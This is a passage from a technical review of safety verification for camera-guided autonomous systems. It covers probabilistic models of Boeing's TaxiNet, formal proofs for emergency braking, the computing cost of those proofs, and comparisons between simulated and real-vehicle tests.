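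With no time limit, these queries are not very informative. Every state in the model leaves some chance of a later failure, so the aircraft is certain to fail eventually, one way or the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps. With a limit of 30, PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds.

### From images to probabilities

The tables come from Boeing's test set of 11,108 images. The model's five offset bands are each 3.2 metres wide, and its three heading bands about 23 degrees. These are the counts for heading:

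| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability in the chain. The network does much better when the aircraft points left, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position.

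At each step, the chain draws an offset estimate and a heading estimate from the tables. The controller then looks up its command:

| Estimated offset | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The aircraft moves to the next band accordingly, and the cycle repeats.

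### Two moves by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre band and points straight. With perfect estimates it would keep going straight. The network reports a centred aircraft as centred 84.2 per cent of the time, as left of centre 1.0 per cent and as right of centre 14.8 per cent. The controller wrongly turns right if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", or if it is "left of centre" with a heading of left or straight. The probability is

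0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.2658

The aircraft is now in the band to the right of centre and points right, so another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. From this band, the network reports "centre" 33.9 per cent of the time and "left of centre" 0.1 per cent. The probability of a second right turn is therefore

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.107 + 0.377) = 0.0368

Multiplying the two gives about 0.98 per cent. Two mistaken left turns add only 0.0005 per cent. The first left turn is fairly common, at 12.1 per cent, but the network recognises a left-pointing aircraft so reliably that a second left turn almost never follows.

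A third move raises the total for heading to about 1.7 per cent. Leaving the taxiway also becomes possible for the first time, with a probability of about 0.9 per cent. None of these figures is a rate per minute or per kilometre, because the model assigns no duration to a move.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time check of the network's internal values for signs that an estimate is wrong. They used a tool called Prophecy on 5,554 other images to find rules, which are combinations of internal values that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. When a new image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After discarding ten images in a row, it aborts.

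Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent pass the check. The network's heading band is correct for 76 per cent of those that pass, compared with 70 per cent of all images, and its offset band is correct for 65.8 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent. The check is fairly crude, since the network also had the correct heading band for 840 of the 1,983 rejected images.

The effect on safety is larger than one would expect from the gain in accuracy. With the tables for images that pass, the two-move calculation gives 0.2370 × 0.0181, or 0.43 per cent, less than half the original figure. Most of the improvement comes from a drop from 10.7 to 4.8 per cent in the rate at which right-pointing aircraft are reported as pointing left.

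### How precise the probabilities are

Every rate in the tables is estimated from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. The intervals were narrower with the run-time check than without it. But FACT could not finish within two hours when the step limit was above four, and in the published code a limit of four allows only three moves.

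Păsăreanu and colleagues had to simplify the interval calculation by leaving out mistakes they had not observed. One such mistake was classifying a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right. It never occurred in 2,101 images, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They could compare results with and without the unobserved mistakes only for the heading property over two moves. Including them increased the running time from 6 to 141 seconds and changed the result very little. This fits the example above, where a rate of 0.14 per cent would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the 0.98. The effect over longer runs is unknown.

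### One average for bright and dark

The intervals account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of images, but not for errors from unrepresentative images. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter and that their distribution stays fixed over time.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* tests the second assumption by dividing the same Boeing images into bright and dark ones. The network outputs the correct heading band for 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. The rate of the mistake that starts most of the failures in the two-move example varies even more. When the aircraft was centred and straight and the network placed it in the centre band, the network output a left heading for 4 per cent of the bright images and 55 per cent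 of the dark ones. The 30.4 per cent in the original table is an average over both conditions and matches neither, and an airport with a different mix of bright and dark conditions would have a different failure probability.

The original analysis also treats offset errors and heading errors as independent, although Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that one could count the pairs instead. The later study counts them and finds that the errors are linked. For an aircraft left of centre and pointing straight, the separate tables predict the estimate "centre, pointing left" for 19 per cent of images, while the joint counts give 30 per cent or more. This link does no harm because the controller turns right either way, but in other states linked errors could raise or lower the risk.

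### When the same mistake repeats

The most doubtful step in the two-move calculation is the multiplication, which treats the second image as independent of the first. On a real taxiway, successive images share the same light and surface, and often the same shadow. The aircraft's own shadow caused trouble for Boeing's network in the simulator.

Suppose a shadow makes the network report a straight aircraft as pointing left, and the shadow is still there in the next image. If the network makes the same mistake again, the controller turns right twice. The probability of passing 35 degrees is then the probability of the first mistake, 26.6 per cent, which is 27 times the calculated figure. If mistaken left turns repeat as well, the total is 38.6 per cent.

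This is an extreme case, since the first turn changes the view and may well end the mistake. The true figure is probably between 0.98 and 38.6 per cent. An analyst would need sequences of images from continuous runs to narrow it down, because the tables contain only counts of individual images.

The run-time check has the same weakness. If the images failed independently, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.179 to the tenth power, about one in 30 million, and the aircraft would almost never abort. But if a shadow causes the first failure, the next nine images probably contain it too. In the worst case, the aircraft would abort on nearly 18 per cent of its moves.

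### Keeping the light constant

The scenario-based analysis partly solves this problem by keeping the lighting constant within each scenario, which lasts 20 steps and has its own table of error rates. The following table gives the probability of failure over two consecutive scenarios. The starting condition holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the figures assume the worst case for the rest.

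| Light | Start centred and straight | Start far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row follows the original approach, in which the light can change from one image to the next. Here that barely affects the average. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If the same share of runs were bright and the light stayed constant during each run, about 33 per cent of runs from a centred start would fail. However, the pooled figure does not show that the risk is 18 times as high in the dark, which an operator would need to know before deciding when to allow taxiing. Within each scenario, the model still treats the network's mistakes as independent from step to step, so it does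 not account for a shadow that causes the same error repeatedly.

Dividing a run into scenarios also reduces computation. For each scenario, the program calculates a matrix A, which gives the probability of ending in each state from each starting state, and a list b of failure probabilities. Two scenarios in a row then have the matrix A₁A₂ and the failure probabilities b₁ + A₁b₂. Preparing both taxiing scenarios and the pooled one took about 80 seconds, and the program could then combine them in any order with almost no further computation.

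If nobody knows the order in advance, a further rule gives an upper limit. The analyst looks for a condition on the aircraft's possible states that keeps the risk of every scenario at or below ε, and that still holds at the end of each scenario if the aircraft has not failed. The risk over k scenarios is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright light alone, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, so the risk over ten scenarios (200 steps) is at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark conditions, it holds with ε = 0.306, so the risk is at most 52 per cent over two scenarios and 84 per cent over five. The study advises taking its error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse. The comparison between bright and dark is probably more reliable than any single figure.

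### Which mistakes the aircraft can tolerate

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) identifies which estimates would be safe, without needing error rates. It starts from the same controller and aircraft model but lets the network output any estimate. A program then works backwards from the error states and removes every estimate that would lead to one. The remaining estimates define the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety.

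The result can serve as a requirement for the network. For example, with three offset bands, three of the nine possible estimates are safe when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the centreline and points more than 11.7 degrees to the right. These are "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left.

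A second version uses only the sequence of estimates, so it can run onboard as a monitor that stops the aircraft before an unsafe command. The monitor is small, with seven states for three offset bands and 301 for 101 bands. The larger one took 82 seconds to compute.

The guarantee depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts. The seven states correspond to the safe combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor starts from a known position and, in effect, tracks the aircraft by following the commands that the estimates produce. If a crosswind or a slipping tyre moved the real aircraft into a different band, the monitor would be tracking the wrong state and could allow a dangerous command.

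The monitor would also stop the aircraft very often. With the error rates published alongside it, the probability of a stop within the first two moves is about 7.7 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that this probability tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A monitor like this might be useful as a final safeguard for a much better network, but with this network the aircraft would seldom finish taxiing.

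### Fitting the controller to the network's errors

All these analyses take the controller as given. DeepDECS instead uses measured error rates to choose the controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) introduced it before the TaxiNet analysis, in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. The method makes separate error tables for estimates that pass a run-time check and estimates that fail it, so the controller can respond differently to each.

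*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), the published version, illustrates this with a robot that may meet another moving machine between two waypoints. A network predicts whether they are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. When the path is clear, the network is right 95 per cent of the time if its prediction passes a confidence check, but only 50 per cent when the prediction fails the check. The program tries different probabilities of waiting after each kind of prediction and runs PRISM on each combination. It keeps the controllers that avoid a collision with at least 90 per cent probability and offer the best trade-offs between safety and journey time.

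Calinescu and colleagues compared these with controllers designed as if the network were always right. The predicted performance of those controllers differed considerably from their actual performance. The team also proved that adding another run-time check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore a check that gives no useful information.

Neither of the DeepDECS test systems steers by camera. The robot's network receives five numbers that describe the other machine's position and motion, and the second system predicts how attentive a driver is from body sensors and car data. For taxiing, DeepDECS might be able to work out when the aircraft should slow down after a suspicious image instead of taking another image, but it would still rely on representative test data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance (2025)* handles changing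 conditions by measuring the errors of an updated network and computing a new controller while the system runs.

### Ranges instead of single rates

A band can also be too wide for one error rate to describe it. An aircraft on the centreline and one 1.5 metres away share the same rates in the TaxiNet model, even if the network does much better at one position than at the other. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise the TaxiNet analysis for ignoring this variation. They replace each rate with a range:

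1. Divide the states into bins, and find a confidence interval for the network's average rate in each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, and measure how much it rises or falls within the bin.
3. Widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of safety for any rates within the ranges. With 20 bins, an analyst needs 99.75 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in the whole result. The confidence intervals for narrower bins need less widening, but they start wider because those bins contain fewer images.

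Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car in the CARLA simulator that brakes when the object detector YOLO11 recognises a stationary vehicle. They measured the detector's error rates on 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 braking tests from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. Models with a single rate per bin never gave a range that included the true probability of safety, at any bin width. Confidence intervals alone included it only with narrow bins, while the widened ranges included it every time.

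This is good evidence that single rates can be misleading, particularly because the test speed was more than three times the speed at which the team collected the images. The guarantee assumes that the true detection rate varies no more within each bin than the fitted curve does, an assumption the team leaves to future work. The model also still treats detections as independent given the distance. A wider range can account for some of the effect of a detector missing the same car in image after image, but the proof does not ensure that the range is wide enough.

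## Emergency braking and the computing cost of a proof

Proofs that account for the camera images have gone furthest on emergency braking. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues either proved safety or found a collision for each of the 10,000 cells in a braking benchmark. This took 1,043 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, or about 43 days on a single GPU, for greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels.

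### A camera that supplies one number

Cai and colleagues introduced the benchmark to test their methods on larger networks than the one for taxiing. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop before the distance between them reaches zero. The distance ranges up to 60 metres and the speed up to 30 metres per second, and a 100-by-100 grid divides these ranges into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

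Twenty times a second, a convolutional network uses the camera image to estimate the distance. A second network takes this estimate and the car's true speed and returns a brake command between 0 and 1. It learned its braking policy through reinforcement learning. The images come from the CARLA simulator, but in the proof, as in the taxiing case, a trained generator replaces the simulator and produces each image from the distance and four hidden variables.

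The analysis allows each of the four hidden variables to range only from −0.01 to 0.01. In Cai and colleagues' description of the networks, these variables follow a standard normal distribution, so all four would fall within those limits in about four of every billion random draws. The proof therefore probably covers little more than one image for each distance.

### What the stopping distance settles

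In much of this benchmark, the outcome doesn't depend on the camera. From 15 metres per second, the car stops in about 45 metres without braking and about 15 metres under full braking. At that speed, any controller is safe if the car starts more than 45 metres away, and no controller can prevent a collision if it starts less than 15 metres away.

The same calculation for the whole grid gives about 3,780 cells that are safe whatever the controller does, and about 3,300 that contain at least one start from which even full braking fails. The outcome depends on the brake commands only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

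The benchmark also does not test whether the car refrains from braking when the road is clear, so a controller that ignored the camera and always braked fully would pass wherever passing is possible. The trained policy is good at emergency braking and comes close to that result. Simulation found collisions in 3,463 cells, only about 150 more than full braking would leave.

### Why the car never slows down in the analysis

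In the one-step analysis, rounding to whole cells moved the car towards the obstacle and also kept it from slowing down. Without braking, the car loses about 0.13 metres per second in one step. Its highest possible speed is then still inside the original cell, so the analysis restores the top speed of that cell. To reach a lower cell, the car must lose at least 0.3 metres per second in one step, which takes a brake command of about 0.64 or more. In the analysis, a car that brakes more gently never slows down and eventually reaches the obstacle.

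Unrolling reduces this error. Cai and colleagues join several copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network that maps the current state to the state several steps later. They round to cells only at the end. Over two steps the car loses 0.25 metres per second without braking, so a brake command of 0.09 is enough to reach a lower cell. Over three steps it loses 0.38 metres per second without braking and always reaches a lower cell.

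To find where a cell leads, their program first simulates runs from it and notes the cells in which they end. It then widens this range one cell at a time until α,β-CROWN proves that no run can end outside it. The results for the three control rates show how much depends on the rounding:

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Steps joined | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
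| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

The published appendix appears to swap the labels for 5 and 20 commands a second, so the order here follows the main text. Settings with the same time between roundings give almost the same result, even though the controllers run at different rates. The number of cells proved safe therefore depends mostly on how often the analysis rounds.

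Each extra step adds another copy of the networks and four more hidden variables, so the three-step problem has 14 inputs. The computing time rose from 125 hours for one step to 169 for two and 374 for three, and problems with more steps were too large to be practical. Cai and colleagues attribute these times to the controller with 10 commands a second, while Akinwande and colleagues give the 374 hours for the version with 20. The joined network is the same size at either rate, so the difference in computing time may be small.

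At 20 commands a second, three-step unrolling left 3,868 cells unresolved. It proved 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the 3,780 that can be proved safe from the stopping distance alone.

### Five attempts at each cell

Akinwande and colleagues use the grid only to divide up the starting states. From each cell they follow a box of possible states through as many as 238 steps, without rounding it back to the grid. They try five methods in turn:

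1. Falsify. The program simulates 5,000 random runs from each cell, followed by a more targeted search. It repeats any failing run in higher-precision arithmetic, and a single confirmed collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Bound forward. For the current box of states, the program bounds the possible images, then the brake commands, then the next states. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.
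3. Refine. The program adjusts the straight-line bounds that replace each ReLU unit, and cuts the cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces. Every piece has to pass.
4. Unroll. It bounds several steps together, as in the earlier method.
5. Work backward. Starting from the collision states, it computes all the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the time left. If the forward box lies outside this set at some step, the cell is safe.

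The last method helps because forward bounds get looser with every step. Suppose that after two seconds the car is at least 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 8 metres per second. It will stop within about 13 metres even without braking, so the analysis can end there without bounding any more images.

| Method | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 unsafe |
| Forward bounds | 2,208 safe |
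| Refinement | 551 safe |
| Unrolling | 3 safe |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 safe |

In all, 6,536 cells are safe and none remain open. The earlier method had found all but one of the unsafe cells, so nearly all the progress is in proving cells safe.

Backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, almost exactly as many as the stopping distance settles. If they are the same cells, only the other 2,762 proofs depend on the controller. Backward analysis also decided all 2,669 cells from the earlier proof, so that proof may not have established anything about the camera or the brake commands.

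The difficult cells also used most of the computing time. The 2,669 cells that the earlier method had settled took less than 10 GPU-hours, while the cells it had left open took about 1,030. The procedure settled 80 per cent of the grid in 160 hours. The last 20 per cent needed another 880 hours, about 26 minutes per cell.

Akinwande and colleagues don't know why unrolling contributed so little. One possible reason is that it mainly removes the error from rounding to the grid, and their forward analysis doesn't round. They ran the software that computes the bounds at two levels of precision and compared the results to look for rounding errors, but they don't claim the results are safe from such errors.

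### Sunlight as a hidden variable

The complete greyscale result still relies on the earlier generator and its narrow hidden variables. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a stochastic world model, a generator whose hidden variables represent physical conditions. Their model has one such variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 degrees (on the horizon) to 90 degrees (directly overhead).

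The state determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's height z changes their appearance. Inside the network, an image consists of several layers of numbers called channels. The model adjusts each channel h by

h ← (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where γ and β are simple linear functions learned in training. Every number in a channel gets the same multiplier and the same offset, so this step can brighten or darken the obstacle but cannot move it. A verifier can bound the product of γ(z) and h with a standard method.

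The team recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, with the sun at a fixed height during each drive. Training took about 30 seconds. The model has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the colour generator from the earlier benchmark.

A proof with this model covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand. It covers any height of the sun, but not rain, fog or a different road. As in the taxiing proof, the hidden variable can take a new value for every image, so the proof even covers runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith between two images.

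On 2,487 frames kept out of training, the world model had a root mean square error of 0.118 and a structural similarity of 0.823, compared with 0.191 and 0.489 for the earlier colour generator. The comparison favours the world model because it received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the older generator had its hidden variables set to the middle of their range. The test frames came from separate drives, but the team recorded them in the same town and in the same way as the world model's training images. The older generator's training images are unpublished and may show different scenes. The world model's error is still about 12 per cent of the brightness range, roughly three times the typical error in taxiing.

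### Colour images and attention

After 550 GPU-hours with the colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 cells that remained open. They estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 hours if the remaining cells are as difficult as they were in greyscale. Backward analysis proved 4,216 of the safe cells, which is more than could be proved from the stopping distance alone, so at least some of these proofs depend on the brake commands.

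This result is for a modified controller, in which Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention network that estimates distance in the released colour version with a convolutional one. An attention network compares parts of the image and uses the results to weight each part. It therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, whereas a convolutional filter multiplies the image by fixed numbers. Bounds on products of uncertain quantities tend to be loose. After replacing the network, Akinwande and colleagues measured how much computation verification would take with attention.

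They ran verification on three distance networks for about 10 GPU-hours each, starting with the same block of 100 cells between 10.8 and 16.8 metres from the obstacle. Each cell in this block contains starting states from which the car would collide if it did not brake.

| Distance network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
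| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Verification of the convolutional network finished the block and continued with other cells. A network with attention, of similar size and accuracy, took about twice as long per cell, 11 minutes instead of 5. At the released size, a cell took nearly an hour. That network was also the most accurate, so choosing the easiest network to verify would more than double the average distance error.

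Cai and colleagues had already analysed a controller that uses attention and issues 10 commands a second. Three-step unrolling took 3,609 hours and left 7.8 per cent of the cells unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues report that the verification problem with the original colour generator does not fit in the memory of their Nvidia H100 GPU.

### Two more state variables

Geng and colleagues analyse a different braking system with larger greyscale images, 96 by 96 pixels. Their controller turns the image directly into a brake command. The car must avoid the obstacle but end the run within 3.5 metres of it, so braking too early can count as a failure. Their world model has no hidden variables and gives exactly one image for each state.

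This case has four state variables: distance, speed, the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking. The last two are uncertain. The starting region is small, with distances from 6 to 8 metres and speeds from 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and the analysis covers only two seconds. Even so, the best method left 55.55 per cent of the region undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor.

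Halving a cell along all four variables produces 16 smaller cells, and this left 80.55 per cent undecided. The better method cuts along one variable at a time. For each variable, it simulates a run from the centre of each half and compares the brake commands, then cuts along the variable that changes them most. If a cell seems to contain both safe and unsafe starts, it instead cuts across the predicted boundary. Over half the cuts were along the two variables that the camera cannot see, because they affect where the car will be when it takes later images.

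Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the surplus in the reachable sets came from the images. On average, bounding the world model and the controller caused 78 per cent of it, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Better verifiers reduce this surplus but are much slower. The table gives the average gap between the lowest and highest possible robustness for ten boxes of starting states.

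| Way of bounding the networks | Gap in robustness | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals | 1.960 | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, mostly forward | 0.624 | 1.85 s |
| Linear bounds, backward (CROWN) | 0.231 | 98 s |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.205 | 149 s |

They chose the second method. The third gives a gap almost two thirds smaller, but it takes 98 seconds per box, so it could process only about eight boxes in 800 seconds.

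### Where each system reaches its limit

The times below come from different processors, so only large differences are meaningful. The network sizes for taxiing and braking include both the generator and the controller.

| System | Numbers per image | Network analysed | State variables | Period covered | Computing time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small TaxiNet, two steps joined | 128 | 234,000 parameters | 2 | Unlimited | 3,955 h | Cost of joining steps |
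| Landing aircraft | 256 | About 35,000 units | 3 | 2 s | About 86 h for all cells | Camera units per pixel |
| Drone in London scene | 7,203 | 5 layers | 3 | 10.5 m | 82 h | Loose pixel ranges |
| Braking, grey | 1,024 | 650,000 parameters | 2 | 11.9 s | 1,043 h | Bounds that loosen over many steps |
| Braking, colour | 3,072 | 250,000 parameters | 2 | 11.9 s | 550 h, 18% open | Computing time; attention |
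| Braking, Geng and colleagues | 9,216 | 68,000 parameters | 4 | 2 s | 800 s, 56% open | Number of state variables |
| Boeing's TaxiNet | 216,000 | None | 2 | 30 steps | Under 0.1 s | Gives only a probability |

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. A grid with 100 intervals for each of four variables has 100 million cells, which would take nearly 1,200 years to analyse on one GPU at the greyscale benchmark's average of about 6 minutes per cell. More pixels make each cell slower to analyse but don't add cells, because the program divides the states, not the images, into cells.

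The full TaxiNet has only two state variables, so the difficulty comes from the size of its images and network rather than the number of cells. Its images contain 70 times as many numbers as the colour braking images and 23 times as many as the images used by Geng and colleagues. The geometric camera that Santa Cruz and Shoukry built for landing would need almost 10 million units just to draw two runway lines in an image of 360 by 200 pixels. A trained generator could be much smaller, but it would have to reproduce detail that Katz and colleagues could ignore because their controller uses only 128 grey pixels. The verifier would also have to bound all 24 layers of Boeing's network.

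## From simulated failures to tests on real vehicles

Every taxiing and braking proof described so far relies on simulated images, as do most of the failures. Few researchers have measured how often a simulated failure also happens on a real vehicle, or how often a run that is safe in simulation is also safe on the vehicle. Habeeb and colleagues justify analysing their drone in simulation by citing 23 runs of one car, in which 62.5 per cent of the simulated failures and 93.3 per cent of the safe simulated runs had the same outcome on the real car.

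### Twenty-three runs on a test track

The car drove at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed copy of part of the site in a driving simulator. They then used Scenic and VerifAI, the tools from the TaxiNet search, to look for dangerous versions of a scene in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly in front could be about 0.4 metres from the bumper in a run that counted as safe.

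About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track, with a dummy pedestrian on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all round | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The 62.5 per cent figure is five unsafe runs out of eight, and the 93.3 per cent figure is 14 safe runs out of 15. These are shares of track runs, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of simulated test cases. Both of the unsafe test cases failed on the track at least once.

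With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 24 to 91 per cent for the first figure and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the second. Both ranges assume that the runs are independent, but the eight runs in the first group repeat only two cases. The team also did not test a group of simulated failures in which the pedestrian starts late, because the track equipment made them hard to reproduce, so it is unknown whether those failures would have recurred on the track.

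Repeated runs of the same case differed a great deal. In one case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres, but one track run came within 1.94 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, which required a person to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the conditions actually achieved on the track. They measured the worst deviation between two trajectories on a scale where a metre or a second counts as 1. This deviation averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, and 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick out useful tests, but not to extend a guarantee from simulation to the real car.

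### A LiDAR result cited for cameras

The car carried three cameras, but its driving software, Apollo, detected obstacles with neural networks that process LiDAR data. LiDAR supplies its own light, so shadows and low sun affect it much less than they affect a camera. The two percentages are therefore very weak evidence about whether a failure caused by a camera image will recur.

The track tests provide little evidence about perception of any kind. When the team replayed the six unsafe runs, they attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and overtaking it. In a fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk round the car. Only the sixth, the run in which the car hit the dummy, failed because of perception. Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

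The track study is good evidence for using simulation to choose physical tests, but it only weakly supports a proof about a camera-guided drone.

### A camera-steered car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulated and real driving using camera-based controllers. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale self-driving model, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. Their simulation had the same track, camera settings and frame rate. They trained three designs of steering network, each once on simulated images and once on real ones. Because the study compares two separately trained networks for each design, some of the differences may come from training rather than from the images or the car.

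All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and reality, but those of the car's position across the track differed, though negligibly for one of the three designs. The physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper corrections, and the networks' commands had higher uncertainty. Comparing steering angles alone would have overstated how well the simulator matched reality.

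Stocco and colleagues then applied 19 disturbances, including blur, noise and fog, to the images during driving, each at five strengths. With three network designs, this gave 285 conditions, and they drove one lap under each in both settings.

| Outcome of the lap | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

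The number of failures hardly changed, from 197 to 206, but the physical car recovered from far fewer of them. The two settings agreed in 58 per cent of conditions on a severity score that also accounts for how early in the lap the car failed. The physical car did worse in 27 per cent and the simulated car in 15 per cent.

The study also found that the physical car failed in 25 of the 86 conditions that the simulated car handled safely, so only 71 per cent of safe results carried over. The published totals imply that between 86 and 91 per cent of simulated failures recurred on the physical car, depending on whether the 86 conditions include any of the deliberate attacks described below. This rate should be compared with 72 per cent, because the disturbances were so harsh that the physical car failed in that share of conditions overall. About 72 per cent of simulated failures would therefore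 have recurred even if the simulator had no predictive value. Recurrence rates depend heavily on the choice of tests, so it would be a mistake to apply them to other systems.

The results were different for deliberate attacks, in which the team added a fixed pattern to every camera frame, computed to push the steering to one side. Severity was the same in simulation and physical tests in 20 of 36 conditions, and worse in simulation in the other 16. One network design failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues think the noise in real images weakens the attack. If so, the pixel patterns that steered the simulated Cessna off the taxiway may also be less effective on a real camera, although those patterns changed with every image and might be harder to disrupt.

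### What image translation changed

The physical Donkey Car has no sensor for its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate position from images. To create its training data, they trained a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one style to another without matched pairs, to make simulated images look like photographs from the real car. The simulator provides the exact position for each image, so the converted images had correct labels. On real photographs, the position network's average error was 2.34 centimetres.

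Image translation changed what the team could measure, but the driving networks never received the converted images, so the study does not show whether translation would make simulated failures more realistic. The 2.34-centimetre error comes from photographs taken with the car standing still at five known offsets. Motion blur could increase that error, and some of the reported difference in position may be estimation error.

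The team also tried to reduce the number of physical tests by driving only in conditions where the simulated network had been more uncertain than the median. This would have skipped 44 of the 86 runs that were safe in simulation and still exposed 21 of the 25 failures. The team describes the loss as 5 per cent, which is the four missed failures divided by all 86 runs. Those four are 16 per cent of the failures, and in each of them the car left the track for good. Uncertainty therefore seems useful for deciding which tests to run first, but not for deciding which to skip.

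### Replacing half of the loop

A difference between simulation and reality can come from the images or from the vehicle's motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two with another small indoor car and four test arrangements:

| Arrangement | Images | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
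| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real |
| Physical test | Real | Real |

In the two middle arrangements, a motion-capture system tracks the real car 100 times a second, and the simulator draws what a camera would see from that position. The car then drives on those images, or on its own camera images with a virtual obstacle added. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion, and that mixed reality came closest to the physical tests. For camera-based controllers, this suggests putting more effort into the camera model than into the equations of motion, although the motion of a small car on an indoor floor is easy to model.

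Some flights reported as real-world experiments are vehicle-in-the-loop tests. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026), a real quadrotor flies through a gate tilted by up to 80 degrees. The quadrotor's network receives an outline of the gate that a computer draws from motion-capture data, so the flights test the motion but not the camera.

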